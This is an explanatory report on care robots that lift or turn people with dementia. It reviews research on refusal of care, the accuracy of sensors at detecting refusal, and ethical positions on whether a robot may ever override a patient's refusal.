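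The guideline cites a Cochrane review (a systematic review of trials) that linked more frequent turning to more staff injuries, and to pain and disturbed sleep for the people being turned. The guideline does not distinguish injuries caused by lifting from injuries caused by being hit. A robot would spare the carer both kinds, but it would also remove a practical limit on force, because a carer who gets kicked has a reason to stop.

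The turning schedule determines how often a struggle can happen. Bergstrom and colleagues calculate that turning someone every two hours means 4,380 turns a year. If a woman resists most of them and her skin can tolerate a four-hour schedule, switching to it would halve the occasions for a struggle and let her sleep longer.

### Distress and later refusals

The emotional harm of forced care is harder to measure. Morris, McCloskey and Bulman (2022), in *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care*, argue that routine, well-meant force harms people in ways that staff stop noticing. They illustrate this with an invented resident, Joe, who cannot bear help with washing. Five staff surround him before his daughter's visit, and two hold his hands while others undress and wash him. Afterwards he is tearful and angry, and he avoids the staff and his own bedroom for the rest of the shift.

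If a real person reacted like Joe, the next attempt at care would probably be harder, and staff might use more force. However, *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* draws on only five papers about dementia care and gives no rates. Those papers list harms including falls, pressure injuries, incontinence and loss of muscle, but they deal partly with restraint in general, so the list can't be read as the effects of a forced turn. *Iatrogenesis* also cites research on psychiatric wards, where unwanted care has had lasting effects on patients. Similar research with people who have dementia has barely begun, according to the paper.

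A person with advanced dementia may forget being turned in bed by force within the hour, but still tense up the next time the same carer or machine comes through the door. Whether people form that kind of aversion to a robot is unknown.

### When waiting becomes neglect

Morris and colleagues, who have all worked as nurses in residential care, do not conclude that staff should always stop. People with dementia who can no longer keep themselves clean or fed are at risk of an early death, and staff cannot simply watch them deteriorate.

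A series of reasonable delays can add up to neglect. Suppose a robot offers to turn the woman at ten in the evening and every half hour after that until six in the morning, and she refuses each time. Each wait is short enough to be safe, but by six she has spent eight hours on the same hip, longer than any interval in the trials. Any rule for weighing the harm of force against the harm of delay has to count the total time since she was last turned, or the robot will defer all night.

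The inquiry into Stafford Hospital in England, which reported in 2013, found that staff had left patients in soiled bedclothes for long periods. Understaffing and poor management caused this neglect, not respect for refusals. But staff who had no time to try properly can easily write "patient refused" on a chart, and a robot could make that entry automatically every time.

*Repositioning for Pressure Injury Prevention* advises staff to look into why someone keeps declining to be turned, and lists pain, cognition and post-traumatic stress as possible reasons. A robot can count and report refusals, but a person has to investigate them early enough in the night for the answer to be useful.

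## What have studies with older people and carers found about refusing a robot?

No published study appears to have examined how people with dementia refuse a robot that lifts them. Researchers have asked older people, relatives and care staff what a robot should do when someone refuses something milder, such as a reminder to go for a walk. They have also measured how volunteers, nearly all of them healthy, react when a robot touches them. The closest evidence comes from an anthropologist's fieldwork in a Japanese care home that tried out a lifting robot. Many carers there were reluctant to use it.

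### Marie, Louis and the home robot

The fullest discussions took place within ACCOMPANY, a European project to develop a robot that helps older people keep living at home. The robot, Care-O-bot, has wheels and one arm. Researchers held 21 focus groups, nine in France and six each in the Netherlands and the UK. *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) lists 122 participants: 55 older people, 30 informal carers (relatives and neighbours) and 37 professional carers. *Care, monitoring, and companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) gives a total of 123 for the same groups.

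The groups discussed invented cases. In one, Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves about. Several times a day the robot suggests that she walk to the window with it, and she ignores it because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. The woman at the bed rail might refuse for the same reasons. But Marie's robot can only talk to her or decline to fetch her a drink, so it can't make her walk.

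Most of the older participants thought Marie's wishes should prevail. They accepted that older people sometimes make choices that are bad for their health, but did not think this entitled a robot to overrule them. One French participant said that "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'". But a British participant who had spent four months sitting in a chair thought the robot should be more forthright, because people need a lot of persuading to get up when they are comfortable and know it will hurt.

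Some older participants also argued that anyone who had agreed to have the robot ought to cooperate with it. Bedaf and colleagues point out that this is in tension with the view that the user should always be in control. The argument is also hard to apply in a care home, where a woman with advanced dementia may never have agreed to the robot, or may have agreed two years ago and forgotten.

The relatives relied mostly on persuasion and accepted that it might fail. Some suggested giving the robot to someone else if its user kept ignoring it. Marie could manage without her reminders, but a person who cannot get out of bed without the robot would lose far more. The threat of losing the robot could pressure that person into accepting unwanted lifts.

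Professional carers agreed that they could not force anyone, but with other clients waiting, they were less willing than relatives to give in. Some could imagine situations, usually involving safety, in which the robot should act against the user's wishes.

Participants disagreed about whether it was good that a robot never tires. Some saw an advantage, since human carers get discouraged. Others thought endless prompting would wear an older person down until she complied, which they regarded as coercion. Many doubted a robot could persuade anyone. One older participant pointed out that it would not recognise when Marie was having a bad day or her leg hurt more than usual. Participants generally wanted a human to explain and negotiate.

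Some participants also seemed to fear that a robot might force a person through painful movements, which they considered unacceptable even as part of treatment. This was the closest the discussions came to a robot moving someone against their will.

The main exception to "no means no" was the case of Louis, who is 75, falls often and will not let the robot tell his family. The prevailing view in every group was that the robot should call for help if he could not get up, even if he had told it not to. The usual compromise was to give him some time first, and one Dutch carer suggested ten minutes. Participants still objected to a robot pressing Marie to walk. An alert takes away some of Louis's privacy, but nobody has to touch him. By the same reasoning, a bedside robot could report a refusal to a nurse, but participants' views on Louis do not support turning a patient who has refused.

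The groups also discussed who else should have a say. Louis's daughters-in-law had taken away his walking sticks so that he would use a frame. Jenkins and Draper report that most participants thought the daughters-in-law should have asked medical staff first. Some thought his sons had a better claim to decide, even though the women did much of the caring. A robot that took instructions from the closest blood relative would match some people's instincts, but that relative might have no legal standing to authorise anything.

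### Where the agreement stops

The ACCOMPANY robot was intended for people without cognitive impairment, and the organisers recruited older participants with no cognitive decline. According to Bedaf and colleagues, the family carers in the groups thought a robot should respect older people's choices unless they were cognitively impaired, in which case letting them decide mattered less. Professional carers made a similar distinction, and some of them spoke of capacity.

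The agreement that a robot should accept a refusal therefore applied to people like Marie, but not to most of the people a lifting robot is meant for. Nobody with dementia took part in the discussion. The carers' exception is also broader than English law allows, because under that law a person's wishes still count even when she lacks capacity.

The groups are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common those reasons are. The participants were volunteers, most had already taken part in the project, and 79% were women. In some groups, one speaker dominated. The researchers found no major differences between the three countries, but each country had so few groups that they could easily have missed some.

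### Encouraging first, then accepting

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked similar questions in a Swiss nursing home. Their robot would find a resident, remind them about a therapy session and walk there with them. The 23 participants were five residents, eight care staff, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they described what mattered at each stage and chose the three most important values from a set of 14 cards. The researchers also held two group discussions. In one, residents saw a real robot act out parts of the task.

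Everyone agreed that a resident who refuses therapy should make the final decision. All the groups except the residents also wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting the refusal. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". Staff and relatives saw encouragement as part of caring for someone, because therapy would do the resident good. The residents did not ask for encouragement, but there were only five of them, so this may mean little. The study does not report whether any of them had dementia.

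It is hard to say how much encouragement is enough. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, then have to judge whether the resident is still deciding or has made up their mind. The therapist doubted that a robot could tell the difference. Two relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, as long as it was polite, and said this was part of respect. For residents, respect meant accepting their decisions. Both groups could therefore agree to a requirement that the robot "treat residents with respect" and still disagree about how it should respond to a refusal.

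The therapists also wanted the robot to tell them about a refusal so that they could step in. Zhong and Schmiedel see this as a compromise, because the robot accepts the refusal and a human decides whether to try again. This can help the resident if the therapist asks what is wrong and discovers, for example, a swollen knee, but it only postpones the pressure if the therapist comes to insist.

Reporting also reduces privacy. One resident was convinced that anything they told the robot would stay confidential, while care staff wanted to hear about residents' physical and mental condition. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot ask permission before passing on health information, but a person with advanced dementia may not understand the question. If the robot then doesn't report that she refused to be turned, staff won't know that she has been lying on the same hip all night.

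Staff were less willing to accept a refusal when they saw an immediate danger. Some residents wanted to walk back from therapy alone, and one member of the care staff said that those who cannot judge the risks should not be allowed to. Missing a session does little harm that day, but a fall in the corridor could break a hip. The ACCOMPANY groups made a similar exception for Louis, although here, stopping a resident from leaving might take force.

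One resident turned down the robot's company because they did not like the idea of telling it where to go, and another because they did not want to burden it. A robot could easily mistake the second refusal, which was only politeness, for a wish to be alone. Someone might likewise refuse a lift because she does not want to be a nuisance, but would accept it if she knew it was no trouble.

Staff also disagree among themselves. Zhong and Schmiedel cite a study of a robot that uses a camera to watch for falls in the bathroom. When an older person asked it to stop filming, medical staff wanted it to comply immediately, while caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job.

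### What the public would permit

Two online surveys asked a wider public about robots and patients who go against medical advice. In Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), the Open Roboethics Initiative, which studies the ethics of robot design, reported 325 responses. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old with alcoholism who cannot fetch things for herself, orders her robot to bring her a drink even though her doctor has told her to stop drinking. In the other, a severely obese man asks for junk food after a stroke.

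More than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly. One respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then give in, much as the Swiss staff wanted it to encourage a resident and then accept the answer.

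This result doesn't show that an institution's wishes should outweigh the patient's, even though a care home or hospital would own most lifting robots. A robot that refuses Emma only withholds something she asked for, whereas the woman at the bed rail is asking the robot to leave her alone. Owning the robot gives a care home no more right to use it on her body than owning a hoist would.

Robohub's *Survey* (2016) invited readers to consider Annie, an elderly woman living at home who refuses her prescribed medicine. Her robot has to weigh her well-being against her privacy and autonomy. The published results come from 223 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their median age was 34, and few worked in health care. For each of eight non-fatal illnesses that Annie might suffer without the medicine, they chose which of 12 responses the robot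 could permissibly make, from asking again to physically restraining her.

Respondents agreed that the robot must never restrain Annie, even if she would otherwise develop severe Parkinson's disease or acute schizophrenia. They thought the robot could ask her again, and preferred this to doing nothing. For the three most severe illnesses, they also accepted the robot telling her doctor or someone she trusted. They disagreed about milder restrictions on her freedom when the illness was severe. At least three-quarters of respondents agreed on only about half of the combinations of response and illness.

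The rejection of restraint is the clearest public view in any of these studies, but the case leaves out most of what a nurse would need to know. Respondents were not told whether Annie understood the decision, which is the main question with someone who has dementia. Restraining a woman to make her take a pill is also more forceful than tilting her a few degrees to take her weight off an open sore. People might judge the two differently, but researchers don't seem to have asked them.

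General attitudes to care robots are more hostile. Robohub's article on Annie cites a survey in 27 European countries in which over half of respondents wanted to ban robots from providing care, and almost 90% were uncomfortable with the idea of robots looking after children or older people. Most respondents probably had to imagine such a robot. Researchers who bring real robots into care homes often report a warmer reception, but those robots usually lead games or exercises and are easy to ignore.

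### When a robot touches someone

People's answers about an imaginary robot may not predict how they react when a real one reaches for them. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology asked students to lie on a hospital bed beside a robot called Cody. The robot reached out, wiped the student's forearm with a towel-covered hand and drew back. It pressed with about 2.4 newtons, roughly the weight of 250 grams. The students had not known it would touch them. The analysis covered 56 students, aged 18 to 29.

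The robot moved the same way each time, but it told half the students that it was cleaning their arm and the other half that everything would be all right, as if the touch were meant to comfort them. In the comfort group, 10 of the 28 students would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with 1 of the 28 in the cleaning group. A patient may likewise accept a robot's arm under her back when it is there to lift her, but dislike the same arm patting her shoulder. Designers who want a robot to soothe people while it lifts them should first test whether that helps.

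All 56 students let the robot touch them a second time, including the 11 who had said they would rather it had not. They were free to leave, but they had volunteered for the study and two experimenters were in the room, so they may have felt obliged to go along with it. If healthy students put up with a touch they did not want, a patient's stillness is weak evidence that she is willing, especially when she depends on the machine to get out of bed. The students also felt less positive after the second touch than after the first.

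Half the students heard the robot speak before it touched them, and the rest heard it afterwards. Those who got the warning felt more agitated and more strongly preferred not to be touched. The researchers had expected the warning to help, but suspect that the robot's voice startled the students and that seeing the arm approach was warning enough.

This result seems to contradict the nursing advice to name each step before doing it. But the students could see the arm coming, unlike a woman being rolled from behind, and the experiment used only one robot voice. The result is not a good reason for a robot to move confused people in silence. Designers should try different voices and wordings with patients, or have a carer do the talking.

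In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) studied 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88 in a hospital in Heidelberg. Each person walked ten metres out and ten metres back beside a wheeled humanoid robot, with a different kind of contact each time, while an experimenter steered the robot by remote control. The table shows the average ratings and the median force between person and robot.

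| Contact with the robot | Overall rating (out of 10) | "Contact was pleasant" (out of 5) | Force (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | – | – |
| Hand on its wrist | 8.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Arms linked | 7.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Forearm resting on its forearm | 8.9 | 4.5 | 14.3 |

Participants gave the highest rating to the contact with the greatest force, so pressure alone did not put them off. They liked linking arms least, and the differences between the other three ratings are too small to mean much. They may have rated linking arms lowest because it kept them close to the robot with little room to move away, and a robot that carries a person leaves her no room. But participants also found linking arms the least natural, which could explain the low rating.

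Leven and colleagues also measured brief changes in how well the participants' skin conducted electricity, which tend to grow with stress. These changes were larger when people linked arms with the robot or rested a forearm on it than when they walked without contact, but only when the researchers used sitting still as the baseline. The type of contact that people rated highest may therefore have been mildly stressful. The larger changes could equally reflect effort or excitement, and heart rate showed no clear effect.

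These participants placed their own arm on the robot and could take it away. They walked well, had normal scores on a test of memory and thinking, and came from lists of people who had joined earlier studies. Leven and colleagues cite a smaller study, closer to ordinary care, in which four older people in a nursing home could choose whether to touch a Pepper robot as they walked with it. Three chose not to. Four people are too few to show how common that preference is, but their choice is notable because the researchers had made it easy to decline.

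### The Hug robot in a Japanese care home

Unlike these robots, Hug lifts people. It is a machine somewhat like a small forklift. In the interview *Relatives and Robots*, the anthropologist James Wright describes seven months of fieldwork in a Japanese care home that was trying out Hug while also introducing PARO and Pepper. He had first spent three months with the engineers behind a very large care robot project, which covered lifting aids, monitors, communication robots, and toilet and bathing aids.

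Residents at the home who needed lifting had to be lifted eight times a day, and 86% of the staff complained of back pain. Even so, many carers were reluctant to use a lifting robot, and some were hostile to the idea. Wright traces this to what lifting meant to carers, who touched residents and joked with them as they lifted. This gave both carers and residents *anshin*, or peace of mind, and some of that contact would be lost if a machine did the lifting.

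The three robots also raised the home's costs and created work, because staff had to look after them as well as the residents. The director eventually decided that none of them had saved enough labour. Similar experiences may help explain why other Japanese care services have stopped using their transfer devices.

We can't tell from the carers' reluctance what the residents wanted. Carers may have been protecting residents from an unpleasant experience or defending a way of working they valued, and many were probably doing both. A resident who dislikes being handled by people, or hates asking for help, might prefer the robot. Residents' reactions to PARO may have been more favourable than the staff's opinion of it.

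Almost all the residents of this home had dementia or a physical disability, so a refusal rule would matter for them. But this was one home, and human carers worked alongside Hug, so somebody was there to notice if a resident pulled away. We can therefore learn little from this home about what would happen if the robot came to the bed without a carer.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic record of how residents like these respond to a lifting robot. Such a record would need to show who pulls away, whether they accept the same lift from a carer, what staff do next, and whether the person resists more the following day. The method already exists, since Featherstone and her colleagues collected much of this information on hospital wards.

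## Can a robot recognise a refusal?

A robot that moves people without a carer at the controls has to detect refusals through its own sensors, such as microphones, cameras, touch-sensitive skin and the motors in its arms. Software turns the readings into a score and compares it with a threshold set by the designers. Most accuracy figures for people with dementia are for detecting something close to refusal, such as spoken words, signs of pain, or agitation. A designer who relies on these figures still has to show that the same signal detects refusal.

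### Speech

A speech recogniser turns a spoken "no" into text, and a second program decides whether the text amounts to a refusal. Researchers usually measure the recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, tested two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper on 83 older Americans reading commands to a voice assistant. The error rate averaged about 32% for people with dementia and 12% for people with normal cognition. Whisper made more errors on quiet voices. The gap between the groups was widest for commands to devices, some only two or three words long. Refusals are often short too, so the gap may also be wide for them.

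The larger of the two versions narrowed the gap. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tested an even larger version on German recordings and still found a gap. When people named objects one at a time, the error rate was 23.6% for those with dementia and 10.9% for those without. When they read a story aloud, the rates were 15.2% and 5.0%.

Real refusals, such as a woman mumbling into her pillow at night, are probably harder to transcribe. The German speakers sat in a quiet room, and Cohn and colleagues left out four people with severe impairment, who struggled to read the commands.

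A word error rate also doesn't show how often a robot would miss a refusal. If the recogniser drops one word from "I do not want to turn", the error rate is 17% whichever word it drops, but losing "not" reverses the meaning, while losing "turn" leaves the refusal clear.

### Faces

Software for detecting pain looks for particular facial movements. *SynPAIN* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard score from 0 to 16. It gives up to 5 points each for a lowered brow, for raised cheeks or tightened eyelids, and for a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, plus 1 point for closed eyes. Where two movements are paired, only the stronger one counts. A woman with 3 points for her brow, 2 for her eyelids, 2 for her upper lip and 1 for closed eyes would score 8.

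The pain-detection model compares each video frame with the same person's face at rest, so that it does not mistake permanent wrinkles for a frown. The test videos showed 95 older adults, 48 of whom had severe dementia and lived in care homes. For those with dementia, the model reached an AUC of 0.79. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random frame showing pain higher than a random frame without pain, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, an older review, reports 0.86 for what appears to be the same model, so the result may depend on details of the test.

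Only about one frame in eight showed pain, so false alarms are a bigger problem than the AUC indicates. Average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, was only 0.40 for people with dementia. Adding computer-generated older faces to the training data raised it to 0.42.

Taati and colleagues also ran a commercial program, FaceReader, on computer-generated faces. It failed to find a face in 12.4% of the images showing pain, compared with 1.2% of the neutral ones. The failure rate was 29.9% for Black faces in pain and 3.6% for white faces in pain. Rates for real patients may differ, but a robot must not treat a missing pain score as a score of zero.

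PainChek, an app approved for clinical use in several countries, looks more accurate, but a human does most of the scoring. According to *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, the software scans the face for three seconds and scores nine items, and the user enters the other 33, including "resisting care". The total scores correlated fairly well with PAINAD scores after movement (0.79) and less well at rest (0.53).

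*The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared the PainChek app with another pain scale in 103 American nursing home residents. The app and the scale agreed in 93% of cases of no pain and 69% of cases of mild pain. Two of the five researchers work for PainChek. These results may not hold for a robot working alone, because nobody would be there to enter the app's 33 manual items.

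Even a perfect pain detector would miss some refusals, because a person can refuse with a calm face. She may also grimace but still want the robot to finish. If the robot holds her against its chest, its cameras may not see her face.

### Posture, heart rate and skin response

The highest accuracy figures come from *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings* (Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of ten patients in a Canadian psychiatric hospital. Cameras tracked each patient as a stick figure, and software measured distances and angles between body parts, such as the gap between torso and feet, which changes when someone kicks. The best model classified 30-second clips as agitated or calm with 95% accuracy. The patients also wore a wristband that recorded movement, pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.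 Models fitted to a single patient's wristband data were 90–99% accurate.

These figures are a poor guide to how the system would perform on a new patient. The researchers split the data at random, so the training and test data came from the same people. Because the clips started one second apart, a test clip could share 29 of its 30 seconds with a training clip. The study also included only patients who could walk, so the cameras recorded behaviour such as pacing, not people resisting in bed.

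The video models were also slow, taking about 15 to 30 seconds to respond. If a robot had turned the 83-year-old woman with paratonia at the pace her carers first used, the turn would have been up to halfway done before the robot had a result.

*Benchmarking Early Agitation Prediction in Community-Dwelling People with Dementia* (2025) used a stricter test, in which each model made predictions for people it had not been trained on. The models used data from motion sensors and health measurements in the homes of 56 people with dementia to predict agitation in the next six hours. One model caught 84% of the periods with agitation and correctly classified 88% of those without. But agitation occurred in little more than 1% of the periods, so about 12 in 13 alarms were false. Another model never raised an alarm and was still 98.75% accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor measure when the event is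 rare.

Systems that detect agitation give uneven results in daily use. *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia* (Farina, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 reports with a median of ten participants. One system detected only 54% of the agitation that people reported, and in one study data were missing 52% of the time.

Models fitted to one person may do better. *Data-Driven Virtual Reality Environment Recommendation for Long-Term Care Residents* cites a study of 17 residents in which such models reached a median AUC of 0.87. But a personal model needs recordings of that person both calm and agitated, which a care home would not have on a new resident's first night. *Multimodal sensing and machine learning for continuous monitoring of agitation in dementia* (Bono, Liu and colleagues, 2025) monitored 42 patients for at least a week each and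 still reported that there was no robust way to detect agitation.

Agitation is also an unreliable sign of refusal. A person may refuse with a steady pulse, and the effort of being lifted may raise the pulse of someone who is willing.

### Touch and force

Sensors on a robot's surface can recognise deliberate signals. In *Robot Tactile Gesture Recognition Based on Full-body Modular E-skin* (2025), workers assembling a metal frame controlled a robot arm by touching it. A poke paused the arm, a double pat sent it to its next position, and a grab closed or opened its gripper. A person with advanced dementia is unlikely to learn these signals, and a frightened person who grabbed the arm could give it the wrong command.

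Without a code, the robot has to interpret ordinary pushes and pulls. *TATIC* (2026), a study of people physically correcting a robot's movements, gives a typical method:

1. Sensors measure the torque at each joint of the arm.
2. Software calculates the torque that the arm's own weight and motion should produce, and subtracts it. What remains is an estimate of the force from outside.
3. The software combines the remainders from all the joints into one number and smooths it over time.
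4. If the number stays above a threshold for a set number of readings, the software registers contact. This stops a brief jolt from counting.

Step 2 becomes much harder when the arm is carrying a person. Leven and colleagues could record the torques with nobody touching the robot and subtract them, because the volunteers only rested a hand or arm on it. In a lift, the expected torque also depends on how heavy the woman is and where her weight rests, and any error in that estimate looks like a push.

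Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is rolling a patient and the force on the arm under her back rises from 200 newtons to 250. She may have pushed against the arm. A spasm could also have added the 50 newtons, as could paratonia stiffening her trunk against the roll, or the weight of her head and shoulder settling onto the arm. All four produce the same reading, so the robot cannot use a force threshold to distinguish them.

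Raising the force threshold at which a robot treats a push as refusal would reduce false alarms but miss refusals from weak people. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), a set of test tasks for care robots, uses pain-onset limits of 100 newtons on the forearm and 60 on the abdomen. Such limits can help prevent injury, but a frail person may refuse with a push far below them.

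The 2025 review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* calls force the clearest guide to a person's immediate intentions, particularly when a person and a robot move an object together. It also lists separating intention from outside disturbances as a practical problem.

### What timing, speech and context add

The robot can learn more from how the force changes over time, especially if it slows or pauses its movement. The table shows what a designer might expect. The entries for paratonia draw on the arm-movement studies described earlier, and the others are working assumptions.

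| Cause | When the force starts | If the robot slows or pauses | Other clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate push | Sometimes before contact | May continue | Words; a hand that follows the robot's arm |
| Spasm | Suddenly, at any point | May continue for a while | A history of spasms |
| Paratonia | Usually just after the movement begins | Usually eases | Stiffness in several directions |
| Shift of body weight | As the body tilts | Settles at a steady level | Head or trunk visibly moving |

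Slowing down is a useful test, but a frightened person may also relax when the robot slows, so a drop in force does not prove that the stiffness was involuntary. *EMG-assessed paratonia* found that healthy people's muscles also respond more to fast, continuous movement, though usually too weakly for an examiner to feel. *Speed Matters*, a review, challenges the textbook view that the rigidity of Parkinson's disease does not depend on speed. If the rigidity does depend on speed, it would be harder to tell from paratonia.

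Much of this research measured single joints, but a robot turning a patient moves her whole trunk. In *Quantitative Analysis of Axial Rigidity at Different Passive Movement Velocities*, a machine bent and straightened people's trunks at controlled speeds. It did not measure significantly higher resistance in people with Parkinson's disease than in healthy people. If a laboratory machine cannot clearly separate those two groups, a robot will have difficulty identifying the cause of one patient's stiffness from force alone.

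Speech can settle some cases. If the force rises as the woman says "get off me", the robot should register a refusal whether or not her muscles are also stiffening involuntarily. But if she says nothing, the force may still be a refusal.

Context also helps. The 14 carers and practitioners interviewed for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) recognised confusion from patterns, such as repeated questions or activity at the wrong time of day, more than from any single sign. A robot could similarly compare today's turn with the last twenty and look for a cause if there was a sudden change. But a note that a woman "always stiffens" could also lead the robot to discount her refusals.

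### Missed refusals and false alarms

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need to know which people really refused. The usual standard is the Resistiveness to Care scale, on which trained observers record 13 behaviours. Shaw, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Electronic Medical Record Documentation of Rejection of Care*, tried to get the same information from nurses' charts. The chart entries that fully matched the observers' scores could classify only 12 of 35 hospital shifts. The observers' scores are also limited because they record behaviour, which may not show what the person meant.

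Suppose this problem is solved and a robot handles people 1,000 times. The person refuses in 100 cases and is willing in the other 900. The robot detects 90% of refusals (its sensitivity) and correctly identifies 90% of willing people as willing (its specificity).

| | Robot detects a refusal | Robot detects none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refuses | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Person is willing | 90 | 810 | 900 |
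| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The robot misses 10 refusals and raises 90 false alarms, which make up half of all its alarms. That share falls as refusals become more common. In the American hospital study of care encounters, people refused 48.9% of the time. At that rate, the same robot would miss 49 refusals and raise 51 false alarms, about a tenth of all its alarms.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend reporting false alarms per day, which gives staff a better idea of the burden. At the original rates, a home that turned 30 residents six times a day would have about 16 false alarms and two missed refusals every day.

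Designers can lower the threshold so that the robot reacts to weaker signs. If this raises sensitivity to 99% and cuts specificity to 70%, the robot misses 1 refusal instead of 10 but raises 270 false alarms instead of 90. That is 20 extra false alarms for each additional refusal it catches, so the change is worthwhile if missing a refusal is more than 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

A low threshold for detecting refusal is often reasonable before the robot has taken any of the person's weight. A false alarm may then cause only a short pause and another question, whereas a missed refusal means moving someone against her will, perhaps without anyone finding out. But if every false alarm delays the turn by half an hour, 20 of them add up to ten hours of waiting. A low threshold is also harder to justify once she is in the air, because stopping is then itself a risk.

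The averages also don't show which residents the errors affect. All ten missed refusals could come from one woman with a faint voice, and many of the false alarms from another whose paratonia sets off the detector whenever the robot turns her. Designers need to report error rates for each person or group as well as for the whole home.

Combining sensors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose three detectors each had 90% sensitivity and specificity, and any one could stop the robot. With independent errors, the robot would miss about one refusal in 1,000 and raise about 244 false alarms per 900 willing people. In practice the errors would overlap, because a weak, drowsy woman gives the microphone, the camera and the force sensors little to detect, and all three may miss the same refusal.

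### What silence should count as

In the worked example, the robot goes ahead 820 times because it has detected no refusal. Under that rule, silence counts as agreement, even when the person has the quiet form of delirium or has not heard the question.

The equipment can also make a person seem silent when they are trying to speak. Cohn and colleagues note that voice systems often listen for a fixed time and can cut off slow speakers, and they recommend longer, adjustable waits. Two people with dementia in their study had trouble saying the word that activates the assistant, so it recorded very few of their commands. A robot that asked whether it could lift them might have recorded no answer while they were still trying to give one.

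The robot's software should record silence as "unclear", a third result alongside refusal and assent. It should give the same result when the camera cannot find the person's face or a sensor has stopped working. Like a nurse, it should record assent only when the person gives a positive sign.

This would put many people with advanced dementia in the "unclear" group almost every time. Ten of the 14 people Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed wanted a carer involved in some situations, including when there was a safety risk or uncertainty. A lifting robot that did this could end up calling a carer most often for the patients it was meant to move without help.

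## Should a robot ever move a person who is refusing?

Suppose the robot correctly detects that the woman at the bed rail does not want to turn. If she lacks capacity, English law sometimes lets a carer override her refusal and turn her, but it does not settle whether a machine should supply the force. The four main positions on this question differ mostly in who decides and when.

### Four positions on override

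The strictest rule is that a robot never overrides a refusal, so only people may use force. A carer holding a struggling woman can feel her tense up and let go at once. A carer who gets kicked or goes home upset also has a reason to stop that a robot lacks. A complete ban is also easy to explain to families and hard for a busy care home to interpret loosely. But it does not prevent carers from using force, and if a nurse decides to turn the woman anyway, two rushed carers may handle her more roughly than a robot would.

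A more permissive rule lets the robot override a refusal if someone with the legal and professional standing to decide, such as the nurse in charge, authorises it at that moment. The nurse can check whether the woman is delirious today, try talking to her and explain the decision afterwards, while the robot provides only the strength. But approving force on a screen is much easier than using it. A nurse who would hesitate to prise the woman's fingers off the rail might approve the robot's tenth request of the night without much thought.

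The robot could instead follow an override that staff and family agreed in advance and wrote into the care plan. People who know the woman well can then set the limits calmly, which may be better than leaving the decision to an agency nurse at three in the morning. Dutch law requires much of this preparation before staff include involuntary care in a plan. However, tonight's refusal may have a cause that nobody foresaw, such as a broken hip. In England, even if the plan allows force, the carer must also reasonably believe at the time that it is necessary.

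Finally, a robot might act alone, but only in an immediate emergency. When a minute's delay could kill someone and nobody is there to decide, requiring a human decision protects no one. Most people would probably want a robot to pull them out of a burning room even if they were too confused at the time to agree. This rule depends heavily on what counts as an emergency, because the robot has to recognise one correctly and a care home under pressure might gradually start treating the risk of a bedsore as one.

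### A turn, soiled sheets and a fire

A routine turn is the easiest case because the woman has intact skin and a good mattress, so it can wait. A robot that may never override a refusal would try again later and call a nurse well before she had lain on her hip for dangerously long. A nurse who can authorise force should also tell the robot to wait, because force is not yet necessary. The emergency rule does not apply. Only the care plan could lead to force here, if it contained a line such as "resists turning, proceed". A home might be tempted to write that line because it would save staff time every night.

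Now suppose the woman has soiled her bed at two in the morning. The only carer on duty is at the other end of the building with a resident who has fallen, and the woman shouts "no" whenever the robot comes near. If the robot never overrides a refusal, she lies in stool until someone comes, which is degrading and may irritate her skin. The emergency rule gives the same result, because her life is not at risk. A care plan could allow the robot to clean her, but it would have to undress and touch her while she fights, which she may experience as an assault.

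A nurse on a video link could at least talk to her and look for another way, such as offering her a warm cloth so she can start washing herself. The Norwegian home nurses who washed people by force in this situation thought leaving them was worse, and after several hours a remote nurse might reasonably decide the same. But a remote nurse can't feel what the robot's hands are doing, as the home nurses could with their own. If the wait is an hour, calling in another carer is better. The home also chose to have one carer on duty, and a robot that can override refusals gives it less reason to hire a second.

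Under a ban on override, the woman could die in a fire if no carer can reach her. Asking for authorisation makes sense only if someone answers within seconds. A care plan works better here than for the soiled sheets, because staff can agree on an evacuation route beforehand and the reason for her refusal matters much less. The emergency rule would let the robot act even if nobody had made a plan.

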